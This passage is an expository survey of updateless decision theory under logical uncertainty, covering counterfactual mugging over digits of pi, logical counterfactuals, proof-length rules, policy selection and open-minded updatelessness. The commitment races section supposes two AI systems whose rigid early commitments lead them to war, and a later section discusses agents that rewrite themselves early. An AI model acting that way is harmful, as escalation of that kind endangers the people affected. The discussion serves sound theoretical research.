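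The problem carries over to a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent the digit's parity, asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on hearing the opposite parity. To make the prediction, Omega needs only to run the agent's program on an input that reports the wrong parity, and a program has an output for that input whether or not the report is true. The agent has four policies:

| Policy | Result if the digit is even | Result if the digit is odd |
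|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if told "even" | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if told "odd" | $10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that considers only the parity it has been told treats Omega's prediction as settled and keeps its $100. It would reason the same way about the other parity, so it ends up with nothing. The agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whether the digit is even or odd, so the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

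In Leong's refined, higher-stakes version, Omega asks for $1 and does $1 million of damage to an agent that it predicts would have refused on the other result. One reader objected that the other result never happened, so there was nobody there to punish. Others replied that Omega did make a prediction about that result and, given the reader's answer, would predict a refusal.

The dilemma shows that an agent can lose real money by ignoring a case it knows to be false, but not that the agent should pay in the original mugging. Demski's distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness* explains why. In all-upside cases, the updateless choice benefits the agent in the situation it is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, where the gain goes to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and whether the trade is good depends entirely on the prior. The agent can also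 pay in the dilemma without being updateless, if it treats its answer to one parity as evidence of its answer to the other.

### Caring about impossible worlds

The coin in the original mugging could have landed the other way without violating mathematics. But an agent that keeps its logical prior goes on making sacrifices for a mathematically impossible world, in which a digit that PA proves to be even is odd. Slepnev found this startling, and asked whether an agent that has calculated that 2 + 2 = 4 should really accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. In 2016, Demski favored accepting such bargains, because that policy has the highest expected value from the logically uncertain point of view.

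One reply to Dai's post suggests that the prior should be uncertain only about what the programmer doesn't know when writing the AI, since that is the earliest moment at which anyone can commit it. A programmer who knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth would build an AI that pays in bargains about the millionth digit but not in bargains about the first. This rules out bargains about 2 + 2, but the AI would still pay over the millionth digit even if it came to find that digit just as obvious.

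The agent may also have to pay repeatedly. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski imagines that the agent pays Omega, and that Omega returns a week later with the same offer on the same coin toss. The prior still gives each side a probability of 1/2, so the expected value is unchanged and the agent pays again. If Omega made the offer every week for a year on the same digit of pi, the agent would pay $5,200 in total over a fact it could have proved before the first visit.

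The agent's prior has to cover how Omega chooses statements as well as the statements themselves. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one commenter considers an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and offers a prize on condition that they are true. An agent that gave each statement a probability of 1/2, regardless of how Omega chose it, would pay every time and never win. If Omega is as likely to pick true statements as false ones, accepting its offers can be profitable on average even when some of the statements are obvious.

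The holders of this view still want the agent to learn mathematics. Slepnev wrote *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. He says that under a good theory, the agent should pay in the mugging, but if someone offers it a plain bet on the same digit, it should compute the digit first.

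The two demands are compatible, because one prior supports both. Take a plain bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Accepting it blind is worth $4,950. Computing the digit and accepting only if it is odd is worth

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000,

so if the computation costs less than $50, the prior itself favours doing it. In the mugging the agent has no such option, since refusing when the digit is even is exactly what forfeits the $10,000. But a procedure that only compares the answers "accept" and "decline" under the prior never considers computing, and takes the plain bet blind. Slepnev and Paul Christiano therefore had their algorithm, UDT 1.5, choose a program to run instead of an answer to give.

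Choosing a program is harder than choosing a policy for coin tosses. Garrabrant explains that an agent unsure only about coins can work out its whole policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. When the agent is unsure about mathematics, its later selves know things the first one could not have worked out. The first agent therefore has to hand control to a more capable program that it does not fully understand, and ensure that the program still acts on the agent's original prior.

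## The case for updating on what one computes

An agent can be updateless about coins and still act on every theorem it proves. Such an agent pays when Omega asks for $100 because a coin landed tails, but when Omega asks because a digit of pi is even, it computes the digit, confirms this and keeps its money. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) considered this the natural policy because it never gives the agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that the agent does badly in a world full of muggings over digits. Others doubt that the agent loses anything, because they doubt that such a mugging has definite rules.

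### How Omega finds out

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov (2009) replaced the coin with a digit of pi, three years before Slepnev did. The post came out of an argument with Dai, who thought that an agent able to compute the digit by the time Omega arrives should plan to compute it and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100, and the agent refuses and loses nothing. If the digit is odd, Omega runs the agent's program to see whether it would pay. The program computes the digit, finds it odd and pays, so Omega hands over $10,000. If each parity has probability 1/2, this plan has an expected value of $5,000, which is $50 more than paying whenever Omega asks.

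Nesov replied that this Omega is supposed to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, and it can't do that by running an unaltered program that computes an odd digit. Nesov's Omega therefore edits the code. The 10,001st decimal digit of pi is 5. Suppose the agent's program has a line that hands over $100 if a subroutine reports that this digit is odd. Omega replaces the test in that line with "false", the value it would have if the digit were even, and runs the edited program. The program doesn't pay, so Omega keeps the $10,000. Nesov pointed out that when we ask what an agent would have done had a coin landed the other way, we likewise replace its record of the coin and leave everything else alone.

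Dai asked how Omega would edit a program to cover the case where 0 is odd or 1 is even. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1, or the 10,001st digit, were even. Whatever Omega computes is more or less arbitrary and depends on how Omega was coded. An agent that knew this code, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself into whatever form Omega would count as paying. Dai argued that no decision procedure can survive problems like this without its agent wanting to change it. This threatens the main argument for keeping a logical prior, which is that an agent that keeps one doesn't want to rewrite itself.

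Nesov argued that the surgery is harmless in the case of the digit. It puts a different number where the subroutine's result would have gone, without making the subroutine compute a wrong digit, and the edited program contains no contradiction. The parity of 1 is harder to change, because so much of what a program does relies on it, but Nesov thought the difference was one of degree.

Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit gets 30 + 8 = 38, but a machine that multiplies in binary may never look up 3 × 3. Nesov replied by asking "which 3 × 3?", because the question makes sense only for a system that stores the fact in an identifiable place. This comes close to Dai's position. Two programs that always give the same answers can store the digit differently, and one of them might have no single line to edit. Nesov acknowledged that the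 digit could be buried in obfuscated code, and suggested that the meaning of the problem determines which part of the program is about the digit. But he gave no procedure for Omega to find that part.

If Omega picks the position of the digit at random, no one has to imagine false mathematics. Omega can find out what the agent would do with an even digit by running the program on position 10,000, where the digit really is 8. But the position is now an observation, like a coin toss, so an agent that updates only on its computations would pay too. The two views therefore disagree only when the position is fixed.

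### What each strategy earns

For a fixed digit, the best strategy depends on how Omega makes its prediction. When the digit is even, Omega asks for the money. When it is odd, Omega might run the program unaltered and report the digit truthfully, edit the program so that the digit counts as even throughout, or run the program unaltered but tell it falsely that the digit is even. Dai accepted that the last version has an objective answer, as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma does.

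| Strategy | Digit even | Digit odd, Omega runs the program | Digit odd, Omega edits the program | Digit odd, Omega gives a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compute the digit and pay only if it is odd | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Trust Omega's report and pay only if told "odd" | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

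Computing the digit earns $50 more on average than paying whenever asked, unless Omega edits programs, in which case it earns $4,950 less. If the agent assigns probability *p* to Omega editing programs, computing is worth 5,000 × (1 − *p*) dollars and paying is worth $4,950, so paying is better once *p* exceeds 1%. Dai was right that an agent can win both ways, but only if it is nearly certain that Omega leaves its program intact.

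Dai later suggested a reason for an agent to pay an editing Omega that doesn't require caring about worlds where pi is different. If the agent knows that Omega edits programs, it can't be sure that its subroutine still works. When the subroutine returns "even", the digit may be even, or the agent may be the edited copy in Omega's test. The agent has observed only the subroutine's output, not the digit, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. Garrabrant's argument about a simulated agent relies on the same doubt. Dai thought the suggestion preserved the common-sense view that a logical truth could not have been otherwise. Nesov preferred to say that the agent knows its source code and is unsure only of what the code will do.

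Like Garrabrant's argument, this answer helps less with an Omega that only reasons about the program, because such an Omega needs an account of what follows from a false statement about pi.

### Whether the question has an answer

One of Slepnev's readers argued that no such account is possible if the agent verifies the digit. When the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find it odd, so it makes no sense to ask what the agent would do after verifying that it is even. Demski disagrees in a reply under *In defense of open minded UDT*, where he expects that in the counterfactual where the digit is even, the agent eventually discovers that it is even. On his reading, changing the digit also changes the result of every calculation of it.

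Philosophers have a longer-running version of this dispute, about conditionals whose "if" part is impossible, which they call *counterpossibles*. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* gives the example "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist". On the best-known theory of conditionals, all counterpossibles are true, because no possible world makes the "if" part true and the rest false. If so, "if the digit were even, the agent would pay" and "if the digit were even, the agent would refuse" are both true, and Omega can't use either. The paper instead treats a conditional whose "if" part contradicts logic as a claim about what would hold if the logical words were used differently. This doesn't obviously help Omega either, since using "even" differently wouldn't change what the agent's program outputs.

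Researchers on UDT and its relatives are divided. Soares and Fallenstein write that it isn't clear whether questions about logical counterfactuals are meaningful, or whether there is a satisfactory way to answer them. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out a close relative of UDT, calls the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. It argues that an agent only has to evaluate narrow impossible suppositions, such as how a predictor's output would change if the agent's procedure had a different output. It also argues that workable methods must exist, because people manage this kind of reasoning.

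That defense works better for suppositions about the agent's own choice than for suppositions about pi. Under any theory, an agent has to compare actions it won't take, but it could avoid asking what would happen if a digit of pi were different. Demski and Garrabrant consider the reply that agents invent their counterfactuals, and say this doesn't remove the problem, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions and we don't yet know what it is. The same reply would fit Dai's position on the digit well, with Omega inventing a counterfactual and the agent having to find out which one.

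### The shortest-proof rule

In the discussion of Slepnev's post, readers proposed a rule that would let Omega predict without editing anything. If the digit is odd, Peano arithmetic proves both "if the digit is even, the program pays" and "if the digit is even, the program refuses", since anything follows from a false assumption. Omega would believe whichever statement has the shorter proof.

Suppose the program computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. Omega can prove that the program refuses if the digit is even just by reading it and following the branch for an even digit. To prove that the program pays if the digit is even, Omega has to compute the digit, find that it is odd and derive the conclusion from the contradiction. The first proof is much shorter when the digit is hard to compute, so Omega predicts a refusal. Nesov's surgery gives the same result, but it requires a line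 of code to replace, and this rule does not.

An objection in the same discussion was that the rule depends on how hard the digit is to compute. If there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, the agent may be unable to make the proof that it pays even shorter, and it would lose the prize for a reason unrelated to its willingness to pay. One reply was that a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory would see no point in committing to a bargain about whether 1 equals 1, because it would already know the answer. That restriction may be right, but Slepnev wanted the agent to go on paying once the digit looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The reply allows this only if the digit's difficulty is judged at the time of the commitment.

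Garrabrant's more general conjecture about proof length fails for the agent whose payment depends on whether PA is consistent. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* attributes the failure to reasoning from effect to cause. In the misleading proof, the agent's action implies that its search for a proof succeeded. This inference is valid, but working out what an action would bring about requires ignoring whatever would normally have caused it. The gap in proof length can also be made arbitrarily large. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length *n*, the misleading proof has a length proportional to the logarithm of *n*, while any proof of the intuitively correct consequence is longer than *n*.

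*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* replaces the yes-or-no rule with a score. Let *S* be a set of axioms that includes the false assumption, and let *d* be the length of the shortest proof of a sentence from *S*. The score for a sentence φ is

$$\nu_S(\varphi) = \frac{d_S(\neg\varphi)}{d_S(\neg\varphi) + d_S(\varphi)},$$

where ¬φ is the negation of φ. If the shortest proof that the agent pays has 100 steps and the shortest proof that it refuses has 9,900, "the agent pays" scores 0.99. The new rule gets the earlier example right once *S* also includes the axiom that PA is consistent. There is then a short proof that the action pays $10, and a proof that it pays nothing has to go through Gödel's theorem.

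Scores stay away from 0 and 1 when the assumption is easy to refute. If *S* leads to a contradiction in ten steps, every sentence has a proof not much longer than that, so no score can be much above 10/11. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* counts this as a possible advantage, since a mathematician can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about a world where an obvious falsehood is true. It also mentions the awkward case of early set theory, where mathematicians reasoned quite sensibly with the axioms before anyone noticed that a contradiction follows from them in a few lines.

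Sam Eisenstat, who found the earlier counterexample, refuted this version as well. He was pessimistic about any approach that needs some mathematical facts to come before others. He said it seemed absurd to ask whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. *Counterfactual Induction*, a later post, builds a variant of logical induction in which proof length gives definite answers about impossible worlds. This requires a generalised kind of probability. Definite answers would meet the objection that the mugging is undefined, but the counterexamples are a reason to doubt that proof length gives the right answers.

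### Caring about statements

Even with a good rule for counterlogicals, an agent might have no reason to care about a world where the digit is even. Nesov objected to Slepnev's "logical degrees of caring" on these grounds in 2012. He argued that statements are part of how an agent describes things, and that the agent should care about the things described. An agent that cares about several possible physical worlds could naturally extend its concern to other abstract structures, but not to sentences about them. Nesov allowed that a prior over structures might be expressed through statements. But PA proves the parity of a given digit of pi, so no structure that satisfies PA has the opposite parity for that digit.

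A commenter in the same discussion explained why this matters for UDT, which normally works with a fixed collection of possible worlds. From an observation, the agent learns only where it is in that collection. From a proof, it can learn that it was wrong about the collection itself. This changes the value of every policy, so the agent has to decide whether to evaluate its policies using its beliefs from before the proof or after it. The commenter had no general answer but thought that in this puzzle the agent should probably refuse.

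Nesov had taken the other side in 2009, when he told Dai that an agent doesn't update on its own mathematical computations. His reason was that the agent has to plan for situations before it knows which are impossible, and those plans affect what happens in the possible ones. Slepnev's successor argument has the same basis, since the AI that writes the successor can reason only from statements. So the objection about structures counts against saying that the agent *cares* about an impossible world, but it doesn't show that a programmer who can't yet compute the digit should write a program that refuses.

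### Learning from other agents

The practical case for updating concerns situations where several agents reason about one another. Soto argues that learning trades off against being updateless. If an agent lets its actions depend on the parity of a digit, it can do better wherever the digit matters, but the version that finds the digit even and the version that finds it odd may work against each other. The agent faces the same choice for every piece of information it could use.

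Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn. An updateless agent reacts to information as its past self would have wanted, so information can't hurt it and it never needs to avoid learning. Soto accepted this description but said the trade-off remains. The prior still has to determine which actions should depend on which information before the agent has learned enough to judge well. No rule settles this for all priors, and two updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that conflict.

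The game of Chicken illustrates the danger. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1, both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −10 if they crash. An agent whose prior gives the other driver a 95% chance of swerving values going straight at

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45,

and swerving at −0.05. It therefore commits itself to going straight. If the other driver has the same prior and commits too, they crash. An agent that first works out what the other driver's program will do, and responds to the answer, swerves and loses only 1. But other drivers who foresee this will commit to going straight against it.

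Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this can turn into a race. Each agent gains by committing before the other does, so each is under pressure to commit before it has thought enough. The order depends on what each agent has learned about the other, and clock time matters only indirectly. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless early is like making a great many commitments at once. He gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They disagree slightly about how to divide the gains from a bargain fairly, so when they meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying and they go to war.

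Kokotajlo answers the objection that capable agents would not be so stupid by saying that agents face pressure to commit early, when they may be less wise than they will later become. Soto adds that greater intelligence may not help, because agents that get better at cooperating also get better at cheating each other. This makes coordination more like beating a copy of oneself at Go than beating a human, whose skill stays fixed as the player improves. A commenter in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* thought that updatelessness should prevent this kind of mistake, since a good prior would account for the danger. Soto answered that a prior has to end somewhere, and that it ends well before the agent knows enough to commit permanently.

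An agent that updates on its computations can keep thinking about the other driver for as long as it likes. If it foresees a mugging over a digit it hasn't computed, it can also bind itself to pay, for instance by building another agent that will. The commenter who defended this position under Soto's post saw no reason to expect many such muggings. Soto agreed that the exact problem will be rare but thought bargaining would produce equivalent ones. The commenter thought Soto's examples mostly showed logical updatelessness leading to terrible decisions, and asked for a realistic case where it helps. The exchange ended without Soto supplying one.

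Soto's objection to the remedy is harder to answer. The agent has to choose its commitments in advance, when it may have thought very little, so it faces the original problem again. Commitment races don't require updateless agents. Kokotajlo's agents are ordinary ones, and they have a motive to commit first because they respond to each other's commitments. Updating on computations therefore removes the danger only until the agent binds itself. The commenter accepted this kind of limit and was willing to lose some value in exchange for a theory that never discourages thought.

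Soto also doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between computations and observations, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The defender replied that the agent's design determines the line, since what arrives through its observation channel is an observation and what it works out internally is a computation. Another commenter pointed out that unlimited computing power would let an agent work out every digit of pi but not how a coin landed. Both replies seem adequate for an agent that does its own arithmetic. It is less clear how they apply to an agent that reads a digit off a calculator, because it gets a mathematical fact through its observation channel.

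### Being wrong about mathematics for good

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) argues that UDT relies too much on the prior. An agent that updates can start with poor beliefs and still do well, because reasonable priors tend to agree after enough evidence, but an updateless agent keeps following the commitments its original beliefs would have favoured. According to the post, if those beliefs include probabilities for mathematical statements, the agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

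Defenders of a fixed prior can reply that the agent still uses what it proves whenever doing so is the best policy under its prior, as with a simple bet on a digit. This reply works only if the prior is right about the value of proofs. Suppose the prior wrongly implies that the agent's proof checker is little better than guesswork. The best policy under that prior ignores most of the checker's results, and no later proof can change the policy, because the agent would have to trust the proof first.

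It is also unclear when an updateless agent should fix its prior. Some supporters of UDT would use a prior from before the agent existed, since others may have predicted its behaviour when deciding whether to build it. But that prior could contain only what pure reasoning reveals about the universe. If the agent fixes its prior later, when it knows some basic facts, why doesn't it just make its commitments then? According to the post, the agent can't think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work out later which ones it would have wanted. On this account, UDT was always partly about limited computing power.

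The post proposes an alternative known on LessWrong as "Son of EDT", which is whatever an agent following evidential decision theory would turn itself into. The agent uses everything it currently knows, including mathematics, to choose a policy for the future. It handles Omega's offers if it anticipated them, but doesn't honour bargains that it would have made only when it knew less.

The post admits that this may share many of UDT's problems. An agent that can rewrite itself freely might do so in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing, and be stuck with the result. It might also make a long series of obscure changes that leave it with a policy nobody can understand. The post suggests not giving a new agent the means to modify itself unless someone can safely undo the changes and restart it. It also says that a carefully built prior might fix UDT by making nearly all commitments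 look bad until the agent is smart enough to choose them well. Son of EDT has an advantage over UDT with logical uncertainty because it can use all the mathematics it has done so far each time it rewrites itself. It may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself.

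## The case for a compromise

An agent could compromise between a prior that contains no mathematics and one that absorbs every theorem it proves. It could think for a while, judge its policies by the probabilities it has at that point, and let the chosen policy use whatever it computes later. Such an agent could pay Omega over a distant digit of pi without treating 2 + 2 = 4 as an open question. The hard part is deciding how long to think first. Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that it was still unclear how to make even the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work.

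### Choosing the policy early

Demski set out one method, policy selection, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It relies on a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. Write *P*ₙ for its probabilities after *n* stages. The agent faces a numbered series of problems, and for problem *n* it does the following:

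1. It runs the inductor for a smaller number of stages, *f*(*n*).
2. It uses these early probabilities to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the later probabilities *P*ₙ as input and returns an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage *n*, gives the result to the policy and takes the action that comes out.

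In symbols, with Π as the list of policies and *a* as the action,

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\left[\,u \mid \text{the agent uses } \pi\,\right], \qquad a = \pi^*(P_n).$$

The agent also occasionally tries policies at random, which is enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. In counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, the agent pays if the inductor cannot determine the digit by stage *f*(*n*).

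The method also handles a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. It leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what is in the closed box. An agent that treats the contents as settled takes both boxes, since that always adds $1,000. The predictor learns to expect this, so the agent gets only the $1,000. Under policy selection, the agent picks its policy at a stage early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The agent's probabilities at that stage link the policy to the prediction, so it picks a policy of taking only the closed box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent does slightly better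 by taking both boxes 4% of the time, for an average of $1,000,040.

Demski went through several other cases:

- A creator runs the agent's code only if it will predictably plant flowers, a chore the agent dislikes but prefers to never existing. The agent plants them if its early probabilities leave open whether it exists. If it starts with axioms about itself or with sense data, it can infer that it exists before it picks a policy, and the method may fail.
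- A predictor sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster is going to happen, or the agent will pay on reading the letter. A policy of paying brings letters whenever there is no disaster and does nothing to prevent disasters, so the agent ignores the letter.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Demski guessed that the agent would cooperate with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's. Two such agents would move towards full cooperation, though each could gain by cooperating a little less.

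Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random tries, and does nothing if the agent crosses by choice. Crossing by choice is safe, but the agent ends up refusing to do it:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Once the inductor's probabilities reflect the proof, the agent gives crossing a low value and crosses only as a random try.
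3. The troll blows up the bridge on random tries, so crossing does lead to an explosion.
4. The agent can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove outright that crossing leads to an explosion.

Demski offered this argument as a sketch and had not checked it in detail. If it is right, a smaller *f*(*n*) only delays the proof, because *f*(*n*) keeps growing and the early probabilities eventually reflect the proof. Trying actions at random prevents the spurious proof about the $10 bill from misleading the agent, but it leads to another spurious proof at the bridge.

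### How early is too early

In the mugging, if *f*(*n*) is large, the inductor settles more digits before the agent picks its policy, and the agent refuses to pay over those digits. If *f*(*n*) is small, the agent picks its policy using probabilities that may be nearly worthless. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays over easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He called policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to stop the inductor.

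*Two Types of Updatelessness* describes a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and raises the question of how many primality tests the agent should apply before picking a policy. The number of tests can change the agent's choice. Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and pays $10,000 if it is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so a policy of paying loses about $56 on average. If the agent first checks that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the chance that it is prime rises to about one in 61, and the same policy gains roughly $65 on average. If the agent keeps testing until it finds a factor, the policy loses $100. No stage of testing stands out as the one that gives the agent's real prior.

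Richard Ngo suggested, in a comment on the post about policy selection, that the agent could choose at an even earlier stage when to pick the policy. But somebody would have to choose that stage too, and the agent's probabilities would be worse then. Someone replied that they preferred to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because an AI that is too updateless may hand control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents.

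The method avoids one objection to a fixed logical prior. Omega's offer seemed to require a definite answer to what would happen if an odd digit were even. An agent that picks its policy before the digit is settled never has to suppose anything it knows to be false. Each amount of thinking gives the agent a different picture of the problem, and Demski doubts that any of these pictures is the correct one.

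### The best average over many rounds

Earlier in 2017, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski instead assumed that the agent has a trusted method for working out what it would have gained by acting differently. Critics say nobody can have such a method. Even having one does not by itself justify paying, because if the digit is even, the method correctly shows that paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

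Demski's agent therefore looks at a whole series of muggings over consecutive digits. Among 1,000 digits, about 500 are even and 500 are odd, so a strategy of paying earns about

(500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100) / 1,000 = $4,950

per round, and refusing earns nothing. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small margin ε. In each round it uses the trusted method to compute the average that every strategy would have earned so far. It keeps the strategy it used in the previous round unless another one beats it by more than ε, in which case it switches to the best.

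Demski proved that this works if each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes disappear in the long run. The agent then eventually stops switching, and its average settles within ε of the best on the list. Without the margin, it might switch forever between two strategies with the same limit.

An earlier proposal, *asymptotic decision theory*, also chooses from a finite list of strategies using a small margin, but it picks the one with the highest expected reward in the present round. By the time Omega asks, the inductor has settled the digit, so an agent using this theory sees no benefit in paying. Such an agent also tries its other strategies at random to learn what they would yield, whereas the averaging agent relies entirely on the trusted method.

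The averaging agent's choice depends on which series its problem belongs to. If the series contains only the even digits, paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses, even though it faces the same request about the same digit. It pays as long as fewer than about 99% of the digits in the series are even, the same threshold that a fixed prior has to meet. The choice of series therefore plays the role of a prior, and Demski's advice to pick the broader series when in doubt is also the usual advice about priors. He compared the method to pretending not to know which problem in the series one has reached. The method also ignores any single decision with permanent effects, such as an early mistake that ruins every later round.

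### Gains that do not depend on the odds

Some updateless choices need no prior. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a policy of taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000, regardless of what the agent believes about pi. Demski calls this an all-upside case. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because only another possible self gains from the payment, and whether paying is worthwhile depends on the odds.

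This matters more for digits than for coins. Everyone agrees on the odds of a fair coin, but the odds on a digit depend on how much computing the agent has done, and nobody has a principled way to say how much should count. An agent can make every all-upside choice without settling that question, but it has to assume an answer to make the mixed-upside ones. For example, if Omega asks for $10 and would have paid $1 million in a world to which the agent assigns a one-in-a-million chance, an agent that pays gives up $10 for an expected gain of $1.

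Demski therefore suggested using two mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and one that gives a weaker guarantee for the rest. Asymptotic decision theory, for example, gets the all-upside benefits without paying in counterfactual muggings. Policy selection gets both kinds of benefit, but it relies on poor early-stage probabilities for both. A reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both cases, because an agent that takes one box rules out the world in which it would have found the box empty. Demski accepted this and restated the distinction as one between choices that rule out possible worlds in a way that is certainly an improvement and choices that do so as a gamble. He later said that he still thought in these terms, but that splitting the problem had not yet led to a solution to either part.

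### Priors that leave something out

So far the agent's prior has covered every possibility that matters, even if some of its probabilities were bad. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent that has never thought of some of these possibilities. Commitment races could push an AI to become updateless before it has thought of them. Ordinary updating can't add them, because it only moves probability between possibilities the agent already has in mind. When a new possibility occurs to a closed-minded agent, it ignores the possibility and sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of the possibility then. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it follows the one that is best under that prior.

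Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken. Alice drives towards a predictor that foresees her policy and makes the best response to it. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks every opponent is such a predictor, so she plans never to swerve and expects the other driver to give way. Then the other driver keeps going straight, and it occurs to her that some drivers are reckless and never swerve. Let *p* be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to facing a reckless driver. Never swerving is worth −10*p*, and a policy of swerving when the other driver goes straight is worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 0.1.

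Alice has revised her prior without updating on what she sees. If *p* is 0.05, she keeps going and crashes, even though only a reckless driver would still be coming at her. The same policy makes the predictor swerve in the other 95% of cases, and under her revised prior that benefit outweighs the occasional crash.

If *p* is above 0.1, a predictor can take advantage of her. It goes straight to make her think of reckless drivers, and she swerves. She gets −1, although the predictor would have given way to a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer following the best policy, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

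They leave logical uncertainty for later work. Taken literally, their definition gives an agent no reason to revise its prior when it computes a digit of pi, since the agent had already considered both parities. But they also allow an agent to change its principles for setting priors as it reflects, and it might conclude that 1/2 was never the right probability for a digit it could have worked out.

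### Lizard World

Demski's 2024 essay *In defense of open minded UDT* lets an agent learn ordinary facts too. It opens with the weekly muggings over a single coin toss or digit of pi. In this version the muggings never end, so an agent that follows UDT never stops paying. One reader thought this showed nothing new, since a single mugging with recurring payments would be the same deal. Demski came to agree that the example mainly persuades people who already share his unease, and he thought his other example, Lizard World, made the point better.

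Suppose that before the agent learned anything, it thought it equally likely to end up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and reward any agent whose policy on Earth is the one an updating agent would follow. If the agent is on Earth, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950. If it is in Lizard World, a policy of refusing Omega on Earth earns it a reward of *L* dollars. Under the prior, the two policies are worth

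paying: 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475  
refusing: 0.5 × *L*

so the agent refuses Omega once *L* is more than $4,950. If Lizard World has a prior probability of only 1%, it refuses once *L* is more than $490,050. The agent may have lived on Earth for years without seeing a lizard. What it has seen determines which part of its policy applies, but Lizard World still counts in full when it compares policies.

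The usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior affects the choice. Demski finds this implausible for a realistic agent. An agent that knows little about its world needs a broad prior to learn about it, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. With a logical prior, some of these worlds are logically impossible, and UDT would keep the lizards in its calculation even after a proof that they cannot exist.

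Readers pointed out that some imaginary worlds would reward paying, so the effects might cancel. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger but did not expect the effects to cancel completely. Another objection was that an updating agent may also believe in strange rewards, such as a god rewarding it after death for never eating apples. That is true, but an updating agent can at least stop caring about Lizard World once it knows it is on Earth.

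### Learning in the end

Demski's essay states two conditions that would keep the lizards in check. Let *P*₀ be the agent's prior, and *P*ₜ the beliefs it would have at time *t* if it had updated on everything it had observed by then.

*Eventual Learning* requires that at each time *t* the agent obeys UDT with prior *P*_{*f*(*t*)}, where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without bound.

*Learning-UDT* requires that for every *n* there is a time *t*ₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to *P*ₙ.

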